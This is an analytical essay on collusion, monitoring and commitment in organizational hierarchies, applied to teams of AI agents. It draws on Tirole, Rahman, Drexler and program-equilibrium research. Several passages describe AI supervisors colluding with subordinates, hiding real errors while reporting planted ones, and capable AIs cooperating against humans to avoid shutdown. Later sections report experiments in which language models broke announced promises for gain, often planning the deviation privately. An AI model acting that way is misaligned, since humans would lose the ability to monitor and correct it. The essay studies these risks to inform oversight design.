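Rewards tied to reports can also fail completely. In one of Tirole's examples, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces for faults, but the principal sees only that the pieces arrive. The principal pays the engineer, who then pays the worker. If the principal pays less when the engineer reports faults, the engineer will report none and share the money with the worker, so the reports are worthless. If the principal later sees some sign of the true quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that sign, which gives the engineer a reason to demand better work. For AIs, the sign might be a test of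 the finished product that neither the supervisor nor the agent controls.

An agent could also pay its supervisor not to monitor it in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. They found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information.

Sometimes the principal does better by tolerating some collusion. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée consider a principal that does not know which auditors are honest, and so has to reward all of them for refusing bribes. In the example above, rewarding a supervisor that cannot bear a loss costs 1 more per job than paying it a fixed 4. If one supervisor in ten takes bribes, fixed pay loses the principal an average of 0.5 per job, so the principal should keep fixed pay and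 tolerate the bribes. It should switch to rewards if more than one in five takes bribes.

### Outside auditors and pairs of supervisors

Heavier penalties for the agent can make bribery harder to prevent. If exposure costs the agent its rent of 10 and a fine of 20, it will pay up to 30 for silence, so the principal has to raise the supervisor's reward to 30 as well. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Kofman and Lawarrée found that the principal should therefore deter the agent less strongly than it could, even if punishment has no upper limit.

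They also distinguished between internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who are expensive but do not collude. According to Mookherjee, the external auditors check the reports of internal auditors who may have taken bribes.

Suppose the principal cannot fine the supervisor but can dismiss it, and the supervisor minds dismissal as much as losing 50. Whenever the supervisor reports finding nothing, there is a one-in-ten chance that the principal sends an outside auditor. If the auditor always finds proof when it exists, the agent will pay at most 9 for the supervisor's silence, since it still has a one-in-ten chance of losing its rent. A supervisor that accepts 9 also faces an average loss of 5 from the risk of dismissal, so a reward of 4 is enough to keep it honest.

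The principal can then offer fixed pay of 2 and a reward of 4, for average pay of 4. It needs the outside auditor on only one job in twenty. If each visit costs 10, the audits cost 0.5 per job, and the principal's gain per job is 0.5, up from zero. But this method requires an auditor that the agent cannot bribe.

If every available supervisor might take bribes, a second supervisor hired to watch the first seems to need a third to watch the second, and so on. Kofman and Lawarrée avoid this regress by having two supervisors check the same agent and placing them in a prisoner's dilemma. If one reports the truth and the other lies, the principal rewards the truthful one and punishes the liar.

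In the example, the agent can offer the two supervisors at most 10 in total, or 5 each. The reward and the punishment are both 6. Each cell lists the first supervisor's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second reports the proof | Second hides it |
|---|---|---|
| First reports the proof | 0, 0 | 6, −1 |
| First hides it | −1, 6 | 5, 5 |

Each supervisor does better by reporting, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which harms agents when they should cooperate but here protects the principal by discouraging collusion. The principal gives a reward only for exposing a lie, so it pays no rewards when both supervisors report.

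Paying two supervisors can cost the principal more than it saves. If each costs 4 per job, they cost 8 and save only 5. Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the principal could send the second supervisor only some of the time. They found that, with realistic limits on rewards and punishments, this prevents collusion only if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that it is second, and the agent does not know whether the supervisor has been told. A supervisor that knows another has already taken a bribe is guaranteed a reward for reporting it, so it will ask for a bribe too large for the agent to pay profitably after bribing the first supervisor.

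Kofman and Lawarrée add that the two supervisors must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same supervisors meet repeatedly. Bigger organizations have an advantage here because a large pool of supervisors makes it easier to avoid both communication and repeated meetings.

### Collusion and the size of the hierarchy

None of these models covers how the difficulty of preventing collusion changes as layers are added, and the few results on this question differ. Mookherjee summarizes a case, sketched by Datta in 1996, in which collusion limits the size of a firm. The principal judges supervisors by auditing production workers in their divisions. Colluders risk exposure because audit reports from successive layers may contradict each other. Contradictions become less likely as the firm grows and adds layers.

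Suppose, for illustration, that colluding is worth 10 to the participants and that they lose 40 if their reports conflict. They will behave honestly as long as the chance of a conflict is at least 25 percent. If that chance is 90 percent with three layers and halves with each added layer, it is 45 percent with four layers and 22.5 percent with five. The firm can therefore have at most four layers without collusion. With a penalty of 400, it could have eight. The limit depends on how quickly the risk of exposure falls as layers are added and how severely the principal can punish.

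Collusion does not limit the firm's size in Tsumagari's model, where neighboring supervisors report on some of the same workers. A worker who wants to hide something has to satisfy every supervisor who reports on that worker, and the number of those supervisors need not change as the firm grows. The contrast suggests that collusion limits size if growth weakens the checks on each supervisor, but not if new supervisors are checked as closely as existing ones.

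Tsumagari's arrangement requires the principal to compare reports from a growing number of supervisors. An AI might do this more easily than a human owner, perhaps by using simple software to find contradictions. Mookherjee concludes that collusion probably helps explain why larger organizations tend to be less productive, but that economists still lack a workable model in which collusion determines a firm's size.

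### Who monitors the monitor?

Even an incorruptible monitor may not bother to look. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract for a monitor whose work takes effort and whose findings nobody else can see. The 2010 draft opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If Ann pays Bob extra for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without checking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to check.

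Ann solves the problem by occasionally taking money from the till in secret. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob therefore has to count the money to be sure of being paid. Airport security similarly adds images of bombs to the X-ray pictures that inspectors check.

In Rahman's formal example, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday. Suppose the principal secretly tells Friday to work 90 percent of the time and to idle the rest. Robinson earns 1.11 if he correctly reports that Friday worked, 10 if he correctly reports that Friday idled, and nothing if he is wrong. Monitoring earns him 2 on average but takes effort worth 1 to him. If he doesn't monitor, he can always report that Friday worked or always report that Friday idled, and either earns him 1 on average. He is therefore equally well off whether or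 not he monitors, and slightly higher pay would make him prefer monitoring.

The principal can test less often if it pays more for passing each test. If Friday idles once in a thousand times, the principal loses very little of his work but has to pay Robinson 1,000 for catching it. If the principal cannot pay that much, it has to test more often.

Rahman also addresses the regress in which each monitor needs another monitor. Suppose Robinson finds a shortcut that no test could distinguish from proper monitoring. His reports must still reveal what Friday does, because otherwise a test could expose the shortcut. The principal therefore doesn't need to forbid it. Robinson might find a further shortcut within that one, but Rahman proves that this sequence ends under reasonable assumptions, such as a limited number of possible actions.

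Rahman acknowledges a weakness in this contract. Friday can tell Robinson what the principal secretly told him to do, and both can then avoid effort without losing pay. Rahman notes that keeping the instructions secret is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing behavior alone, but the contract gives them no reason to keep the secret. The monitor also cannot give Friday his secret instructions, which is a problem in a hierarchy where supervisors both assign and check work. The principal would need separate testers outside the chain of command.

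Software could very cheaply plant known errors in the work of AI agents to test whether their AI supervisor reports them. These tests would fail if the supervisor could tell planted errors from real ones, because it could then report the planted errors and conceal the real ones.

Rewarding AI supervisors and their subordinates for their team's performance could make the problem worse. Rahman describes a contract, which he attributes to the economist Bengt Holmström, that pays everyone if the news about the work is good and no one if it is bad. This works when the news is public. When it comes only from the supervisor, Robinson, he reports good news without checking the work, and the worker, Friday, stops working. Friday does not have to bribe him, because the team reward already pays him for reporting good news. A team reward therefore needs a measure of success that does not depend on the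 team's own reports.

### Using many AIs without collusion

In the economic models, the principal can design the contracts and knows roughly what the agents can do. Both assumptions may fail when the agents are AIs much more capable than their principal. Drexler nevertheless argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could safely use many such systems, without trusting any of them, by making the systems check one another. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

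| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that hinder it |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion succeeds even if some refuse | One refusal is enough to ruin it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe |
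| All know that these conditions hold | Little shared knowledge of the circumstances |

Drexler thinks that developers would often choose the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. Several different systems competing to propose answers should give better results than one, and independent critics help find mistakes. Developers can also give each system only the information it needs for its task.

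The benefit of large numbers depends on the other conditions. If each of twenty critics has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a false answer, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 12 percent. With a hundred critics, it is less than 0.003 percent. But if all the critics reason alike, a hundred may be no safer than one. Large numbers also give little protection when a plan can succeed without everyone's help. If an attack needs only 600 of 1,000 agents, the other 400 cannot prevent it merely by refusing to join.

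Drexler's critics have replied mostly in forum comments, without a formal model. Suppose that humans have arranged the incentives of twenty AIs, all far more capable than people, so that each should betray the rest, but the AIs could do better by cooperating against the humans. The critics consider it naive to expect such AIs to accept the worse outcome when all of them can see a better one. Each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. They would not need shared goals, because two AIs with different plans for the world might both prefer an even chance of getting their way to being shut down by humans.

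Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so to refute him, critics would have to show that every arrangement fails. He also doubts that very capable systems must be agents with lasting goals of their own. Even if they were, he argues, they would know that the systems around them had different goals and that some had the job of exposing them, so collusion would look risky. Engineers could also save a system's state and run it again with different inputs to see whether it would lie under other circumstances.

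His logic is right, but a developer still has to know whether its own arrangement is one of those that work. That depends partly on how well the AIs can predict each other. In the game between two supervisors above, suppose each believes with probability p that the other will make the same choice, and treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Hiding the proof then brings an average of 5p − (1 − p), and reporting it brings 6(1 − p), so hiding is better if p is above about 58 percent. Preventing the supervisors from exchanging messages would not help if they could predict each other this well.

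The principal can respond with a larger punishment. If the punishment is 50 instead of 6, p has to exceed 91 percent before hiding pays. As the punishment grows, the required probability approaches 100 percent, which only near-perfect predictors or copies of the same AI could reach. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for AIs that reason very much alike, and for principals that have little power to punish them. (An AI that does not treat its own choice as evidence of the other's would report the proof whatever the value of p.)

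Drexler's conditions are also harder to meet in a hierarchy than in a group of systems that answer separate questions, because a supervisor deals with the same subordinates repeatedly, and they have to communicate and understand a common task. In Drexler's proposal, AIs compete to suggest plans, people choose among them with the help of AI advisers, and separate specialized systems carry out the plans and monitor the results. If he is right, an organization can use many AIs side by side without relying on their loyalty, but it would have to keep the overseers separate from the agents doing the work. An AI manager that both directs its subordinates and reports on them could still be bribed in the way Tirole described.

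## Whether commitments hold inside a hierarchy

Tirole assumed that a supervisor and an agent could make a binding secret deal. Real colluders have no court to enforce their deal, so either may break it. Honest promises in a hierarchy can fail for the same reason. For example, a manager that promises extra computing time for early work gains by keeping the time once it has the work.

A subordinate can believe such a promise if someone above the manager punishes broken promises, or if a bad reputation would hurt the manager more than giving up the computing time. The manager could also use a binding device, such as a program that releases the time automatically on delivery. Enforcement from above can work in every layer except the top one, where the principal's promises depend on reputation or a binding device.

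### How late a defection can come to light

Reputation matters only if the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs used earlier: T = 5 for a lone defector, R = 3 for each of two cooperators, and P = 1 for each of two defectors. Each round counts d times as much as the one before, where d is between 0 and 1. We can read d as the agents' patience or as the chance of another round. If that chance is 0.99, the agents play 100 rounds on average.

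Both agents cooperate until they learn of a defection, and then defect for ever. But a defection comes to light only after k rounds. An agent that defects therefore gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d).

Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good if

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 0.5, so d must be at least 0.5 if a defection is detected after one round, and at least about 0.933 if detection takes ten rounds. Agents with a d of 0.99 can sustain cooperation when detection takes up to 68 rounds.

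This could limit the depth of a hierarchy. If only the top principal can punish, and news of a defection takes ten rounds to pass up each layer, agents with a d of 0.99 will cooperate across six layers but not seven. The limit disappears if the principal can read the bottom layer's records directly, because the delay then no longer grows with the number of layers. A larger penalty can also deter defection. With a delay of 100 rounds, a single fine of about 147 on discovery, added to the loss of future cooperation, would be enough. The agent must have that much to lose, and the fine is roughly half of what cooperating for ever is worth.

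The formula assumes that the cheated agent always discovers the defection, but only after a delay, as when faulty work causes trouble later. It also assumes that a defector cannot escape punishment by leaving or by returning under another name. Finally, it assumes that the two agents carry out the punishment, even though both would be better off forgiving the defection and starting again. If an agent expects to be forgiven, the threat of punishment deters it less.

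False alarms make cooperation harder to sustain. If each round has a 1 percent chance that a mistaken report permanently ends cooperation, the effective weight on the next round falls from 0.99 to about 0.98, and the longest tolerable delay falls from 68 rounds to 34. Even if neither agent ever defects, cooperation will end after about 100 rounds on average.

Agents can limit this damage by punishing for a fixed time instead of forever. With a d of 0.99 and a delay of ten rounds, a punishment of twelve rounds is long enough to deter defection. With a delay of 60 rounds, the punishment has to last about 175 rounds, so slow discovery also makes each false alarm more harmful.

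If both agents know which round is the last, they have no incentive to cooperate in any round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then. Since they will do so whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested cooperation among language models in games where chance decided after each round whether another would follow.

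A subordinate AI that exists for only one task knows when its last round will be, so it lacks the reason to be honest that a longer relationship would give it. Assigning a supervisor to each agent for only one job, as a defense against collusion, takes away the same reason for the two to be honest with each other.

### A manager's reputation

Economists call an agreement a relational contract when it is enforced by the value of a continuing relationship rather than by a court. Suppose a manager makes a profit of 1 per round from each of ten subordinates, after paying the promised bonuses, and discounts future profit by a factor of d = 0.9 per round. The future profit from one subordinate is then worth 9. If only the cheated subordinate stops cooperating after a broken promise, the manager will pay a promised bonus only if it is at most 9. If all ten stop, the manager would lose 90, so each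 subordinate can trust it to pay a much larger bonus.

The advantage of having more subordinates depends on when their bonuses fall due. If the manager owes all ten subordinates at once, it can break all ten promises and lose no more than it would by breaking one, so each subordinate can again count on only 9. But when the bonuses are spread out over time, a manager with more subordinates has more to lose from each broken promise, and in this respect a wide span of control makes commitment easier.

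The subordinates must also remember what the manager did and be able to tell each other. An AI agent that starts every job without a record of earlier ones cannot take its manager's broken promises into account. A bad reputation also does little harm to a manager that can replace its subordinates with new ones that don't know about it. A manager that wants its promises to be believed would therefore have to let its subordinates keep records that the manager cannot erase.

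### When the principal changes the terms

Subordinates also hold back when they expect success to worsen their terms, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose an AI agent receives 15 hours of computing time for each job and may keep what it doesn't use. It could develop a method that does the job in 10 hours, but developing it would take 8 hours of its own computing time. If the principal cuts the allowance to 10 hours after the first fast job, the agent gains 5 hours and loses 8, so it won't develop the method. If the principal can commit to keeping the allowance at 15 hours for two fast jobs, the agent gains 10 hours, so it develops the method, and the principal saves 5 hours on every job from the third on.

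A principal can also lose from a change of terms that both sides welcome. Suppose a job consists of one or two units of work. The first unit is worth 10 to the principal and the second is worth 6. Each unit costs the agent 2 if the job is easy and 5 if it is hard. Easy and hard jobs are equally common, and only the agent knows which it has.

If the principal wants two units on every job, it has to pay 10, and its profit is 6. It can do better by asking for only one unit on hard jobs and paying 5 for it. An agent with an easy job could then gain 3 by claiming that the job is hard, so the principal has to pay 7 for two units on easy jobs, which gives the agent the same gain. The principal's profit is then 9 on easy jobs and 5 on hard ones, or 7 on average.

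But once an agent has reported a hard job, the principal knows that a second unit would cost the agent 5 and be worth 6. It will offer a little over 5 for that unit, and the agent will accept. If an agent with an easy job foresees this offer, it will also claim that its job is hard, since it can then gain 3 on each unit, or 6 in all. To get honest reports, the principal must again pay 10 for two units, and its average profit falls back to 6. It loses 1 per job because it cannot commit to refusing a deal that both sides want.

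Mookherjee describes a remedy that Beaudry and Poitevin proposed in 1995. The principal asks for no report, offers 5 for one unit and 7 for two, and lets the agent decide how much to produce. By the time the principal can tell what kind of job it was, the work is finished and only the payment could still change. Any change would help one side at the other's expense, so they cannot agree on one, and the principal makes its profit of 7. Delegation does better than central control here, whereas under the conditions of the revelation principle it could at best match it.

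Letting the agent decide on its own prevents renegotiation only if nobody can reopen the job, and software tasks are often easy to reopen. It also has a drawback if the principal learns something useful at the same time as the agent, such as how much customers will pay. Poitevin pointed out that the agent cannot take this information into account unless the principal shares it, and communication makes the agreement vulnerable to renegotiation again.

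A principal can also hand a decision to someone with different incentives. Governments tempted to create inflation before an election leave interest rates to an independent central bank. Mookherjee discusses a model by Crémer in which an owner threatens to fire anyone caught shirking. If the shirker is an able worker, the owner would rather keep them than hire an unknown replacement, so able workers can ignore the threat. The owner could instead leave firing to a manager who loses pay for keeping unproductive workers.

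Mookherjee doubts that this solves the problem. When the manager catches an able worker shirking, the owner will want to waive the manager's penalty so that the worker can stay, and neither the manager nor the worker will object. The owner has to commit not to interfere, and it is unclear why that would be easier than committing to the threat. An AI principal could leave the decision to a fixed program, but it would still have to give up the power to change the program.

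### Programs that read each other

Two parties can also make their commitments depend on each other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts do this, because each side is bound only if the other is. In a program equilibrium, computer programs do the same without a court. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to Howard (1988) and its further formal development to Tennenholtz (2004).

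Suppose two players in a single prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses an action. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both players cooperate and get 3. If one player submitted a different program, the other program would defect and that player would get at most 1, so neither can gain by switching, even without future rounds or reputation.

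Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. They don't guarantee a good outcome, because, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

Exact comparison is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a program that differs from the original only in a comment. The original would still defect against it, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does.

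A program can tolerate such differences by looking for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") searches through proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if it finds one. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself.

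If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. This conditional can be proved from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, a proof that both cooperate therefore exists, so the programs find it and cooperate. A full argument also has to show that the proof is short enough for the programs to find, which requires a version of the theorem for limited proof lengths.

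Another way is to run the opponent's program to see what it does. Two programs that run each other could go on forever, so *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that sometimes cooperates without running its opponent and otherwise does what its opponent does against it. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

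Suppose the program cooperates 5 percent of the time without running its opponent, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, one runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on, until one cooperates without running its opponent. This chain has 20 programs on average. Each program in it copies the choice to cooperate, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects gets 1.2 on average against this one, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

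Simulation in this simple form can secure cooperation between two agents but not within a large team. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, a program that has to run two others starts almost two new simulations on average, each of those starts almost two more, and the number grows exponentially. In a group of ten, where each program runs the other nine, the expected number of simulations stays finite only if each program cooperates without running the others more than 89 percent of the time. A defector could then take advantage of the group almost every time.

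### Can one AI read another?

A trained neural network is a program in the sense that anyone with a copy can run it. But researchers cannot in general work out how it will act in a new situation from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. So it may not help two AIs to show each other their weights.

Exact comparison would still work, since two AIs can easily check that their files are identical. They would also have to compare their instructions and memories, because these can change how the same network behaves. A supervisor and its subordinate have different instructions almost by definition.

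Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to verify a general program written by an adversary. In a 2013 open tournament, programmers submitted arbitrary programs that received each other's code. Glass reports that attempts to analyze the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

Simulating another AI requires a working copy of it, including its memory and the information it will act on, but doesn't require anyone to understand its weights. The simulated AI must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. A principal could often copy its subordinates, since it may control the computers they run on, but they could rarely copy the principal. Simulation might therefore help upper layers trust lower ones without making the principal's own promises more credible.

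Much of the debate about whether very advanced AIs could trust each other this way has taken place in online forums. Some contributors think that reading a learned network can't establish perfect trust. Others reply that source code is only a simplifying assumption, and that AIs could learn to predict each other as they learn to predict anything else. This reply is plausible as far as it goes, because cooperation doesn't require perfect prediction. Suppose each agent cooperates when it judges the other to be a conditional cooperator like itself, and its judgments are right 88 percent of the time. Two such agents average about 2.87 each, while an agent that always defects averages 1.48 against one of them. Conditional cooperation remains better as long as accuracy is above about 63 percent.

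In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the code contained no comments or class names that hinted at the strategy, and 84 percent when every name was a meaningless string. The people who wrote these strategies were not trying to fool a reader, and accuracy might be considerably lower for an agent that wants others to mistake it for a cooperator.

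An AI could also get around the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short program to act on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that others can inspect and test such a program. Anyone relying on it would still need to know that the program they read is the one that will act, and that the AI cannot override it. In a hierarchy, a principal that runs the shared computers could guarantee this for its subordinates' programs, but it could less easily give subordinates the same guarantee about its own. Many of a manager's decisions are also too varied for a short program to make.

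### Experiments with readable strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs for each other to read. All the agents used the language model Kimi K2. Some had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game. From the second stage on, each agent could study its opponent's previous program. The experimenters repeated each pairing ten times, in both the prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid.

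The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, both the honest and the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoff maximizers took over in the coin game. These results are only weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs relied on reading code mostly in the first stage and later responded more to the history of play. Because each program played ten rounds, tit for tat could explain much of the cooperation.

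Glass wrote the strategies in plain English instead of code. In his game, one player, the dictator, reads the other player's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, read both strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played in every combination and in both roles. The winning strategy shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always kept everything came last, because only the one that always shared would share with it.

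An agent gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, so the game favored cooperation. The model also applied every strategy as written. The tournament therefore shows what readable rules can achieve if they are binding, but not whether an AI agent would follow its own stated rule when it could gain by breaking it.

### Experiments with promises

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models keep promises that nothing enforces. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models six one-off games with three to five players. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of the scenarios. Most departures served the model's own interest, and the models usually did not acknowledge in their written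 reasoning that they had broken a promise.

The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Breaking a promise also had no later consequences for the models, and in several of the games it gave the higher payoff. The theory predicts roughly this result for promises without enforcement or reputation.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed both of these features. Five agents played together for ten rounds. In each round they planned privately, made their own announcements, acted, and then saw what everyone had done. How often they broke their word depended greatly on the game.

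| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Where the rates were highest, the models had already described the deviation in their private plans in more than 90 percent of cases. These plans are generated text and may not show what caused the behavior. The models were also told to maximize their own outcome, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents with other instructions would behave.

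Playing repeated rounds sometimes made the agents more honest. In a game where diners split the bill equally and each is tempted to order an expensive meal, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6 percent did in the second. The rate then stayed between 12 and 28 percent. GPT-5.2 broke its word in 90 to 100 percent of cases throughout. Agents could also be honest without cooperating. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they soon announced truthfully that they would order the expensive meal, and everyone got the poor payoff of mutual defection.

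The most direct warning for hierarchies comes from groups that mixed different models. Llama tended to adjust its choice to what others announced, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated announcements as non-binding. In the dining game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. This gap lasted from the first round through the tenth, though the gaps in other games were much smaller. A principal that combines models from different developers could create such misunderstandings without any agent changing its behavior.

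Tewolde and colleagues compared ways to make cooperation worthwhile. They had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and scored the average payoff on a scale from 0 percent (what players get if everyone defects) to 100 percent (what they get if everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single game | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
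| New partners, with a record of their past actions | 32% |
| New partners, with a record that also covers their past partners | 23% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% |

In theory, repetition, the fuller record, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation. The chance of another round was 0.8, and by the condition above, the study's prisoner's dilemma required only 0.5. Changing the chance to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference with a fixed partner, but all three values are above the threshold, so this doesn't test whether the models respond to the threshold.

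The weak results with new partners matter for large organizations, where most agents rarely meet the same colleague twice. The models used the records poorly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. This weakness may be temporary. In a simulated population where the more successful models became more common, the average result rose to 99 percent with a fixed partner and to about 100 percent with mediators or contracts.

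The agents proposed and voted on the contracts, but the experiment's software enforced the payments required by the winning contract. A principal can likewise enforce contracts among the agents below it. Its own promises would be equally reliable only if something it could not overrule controlled the payments.

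## Self-control in an agent made of parts

A principal that can overrule its own promises can also overrule its plans. For example, someone may decide in the afternoon to skip dessert and then order it at dinner, without pressure from anyone else. Economists have modeled such a person as a small organization in which one part plans and others carry out the plans. In this model, self-control is a composite agent's ability to make its parts, or its later selves, follow its plans. If individual agents lack this ability, every layer of a hierarchy has another source of control loss.

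### A plan that fails when the day comes

Suppose an agent counts a reward at full value if it comes today and at half value if it comes on any later day. Tomorrow it will have to choose between 10 at once and 15 a day later. Today both rewards are in the future, so they are worth 5 and 7.5, and the agent plans to wait for the 15. When tomorrow comes, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is still worth only 7.5, so the agent takes the 10, even though it has learned nothing new.

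An agent can discount the future without this reversal. If each day of delay halved a reward's value, then a day before the 10 was available, it would be worth 5 and the 15 would be worth 3.75, so the agent would plan to take the 10 and would do so. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that plans generally hold only under exponential discounting, where each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Under exponential discounting, anyone who prefers 10 now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 weeks (*Procrastination Talk*, lecture slides, 2014).

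The agent in the example can restore its plan by arranging a penalty for taking the 10. A penalty due at the moment of choice has to be above 2.5, because 10 minus 2.5 is 7.5. One due a day later has to be above 5, because the agent will count it at half value too. If the penalty is large enough, the agent won't take the 10 and so will never incur it.

To use this remedy, the agent must foresee its own weakness and set up the penalty in advance. The penalty must reliably follow the early choice, and canceling it must also reduce the agent's payoff by more than 2.5. If canceling reduced the payoff by only 1, the agent would cancel even a very large penalty and take the 10, leaving it with 9 instead of 7.5.

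### The planner and the doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, divided a person into a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, who each control one period and care only about it. Shefrin (2025) calls this the first formal economic model of individual choice with two systems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed the model among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics.

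Shefrin and Thaler (1978) set out the details in a draft with the same title. The doer in period t chooses how much to consume, c_t, and gets satisfaction Z_t(c_t), which always rises with consumption. The planner wants to maximize V(Z_1, …, Z_T), a function of every doer's satisfaction. Total consumption cannot exceed lifetime income Y. If nothing restrained the first doer, it would borrow against all future income and spend all of Y, leaving nothing for the others.

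The planner can impose a rule that limits what a doer can do, such as a ban on borrowing. It can also change what a doer wants, such as by making it feel guilty about spending. In the model, guilt reduces both how much a doer spends and how much it enjoys that spending. The planner therefore adds guilt only until the harm to the present doer equals the benefit to later ones. A rule does not reduce anyone's enjoyment, but it works poorly in unforeseen situations, and a strict rule usually needs someone else to enforce it.

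Shefrin and Thaler take two illustrations from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the Sirens' song, a rule enforced from outside. He cannot tie up the crew, because they have to row, so he removes the temptation by plugging their ears with wax.

They also compare the planner to a bank owner who judges loan applicants by a credit score and an interview. Suppose the owner hires a loan officer who is just as skilled but does not keep the profits. The officer may be careless or favor friends, so the owner may drop interviews and rely on the score alone, even though interviews would improve a loyal officer's decisions. The owner could also let the officer decide only when the score is in the middle range, ban loans to friends, check a random sample of decisions, or tie the officer's pay to profits. People use similar methods on themselves when they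 borrow only to buy a house or a car, or keep the refrigerator empty.

The model explains why some people take out a loan secured by their savings account instead of withdrawing the money, even though the loan charges more interest than the savings earn. They may have a rule against spending their savings. The model also predicts that people who have to save through a pension plan will not reduce their other saving by the same amount. Shefrin and Thaler cite a 1974 study by Munnell that found no significant reduction, though people who like to save may also prefer employers that offer pensions.

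The comparison with a firm is imperfect. An owner can dismiss a loan officer, withhold wages or go to court, but a planner cannot replace a doer and has no separate resources to reward it with. The doer has full control during its own period, so the planner has to rely on whatever it arranged beforehand. The planner also cares about the doer's enjoyment for its own sake, whereas an owner only needs to pay an officer enough to stay.

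In other respects the planner has an easier task than the owner. It knows exactly what each doer wants, so it does not have to pay for private information. The doers are never active at the same time, so they cannot make secret deals of the kind Tirole described. An AI developer could make the planner more like the owner by putting it in a separate program that can block the doer's actions, but that would turn self-control into ordinary supervision, with the problems described in earlier sections.

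### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower without assuming a planner. His *Recursive Self-Prediction* describes similar choices at different times as moves in a game that resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, played by a person's successive selves. Someone tempted to smoke may treat today's cigarette as a test case, reasoning that if they give in now, they will probably give in next time too.

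Suppose the agent in the example faces the same choice on three occasions and expects its later selves to do whatever it does today. Giving in each time is worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, and waiting each time is worth 3 × 7.5 = 22.5, so the agent waits. With only two occasions, giving in and waiting are both worth 15. The prospect of further choices can therefore replace the penalty, as long as the agent believes today's choice will affect them.

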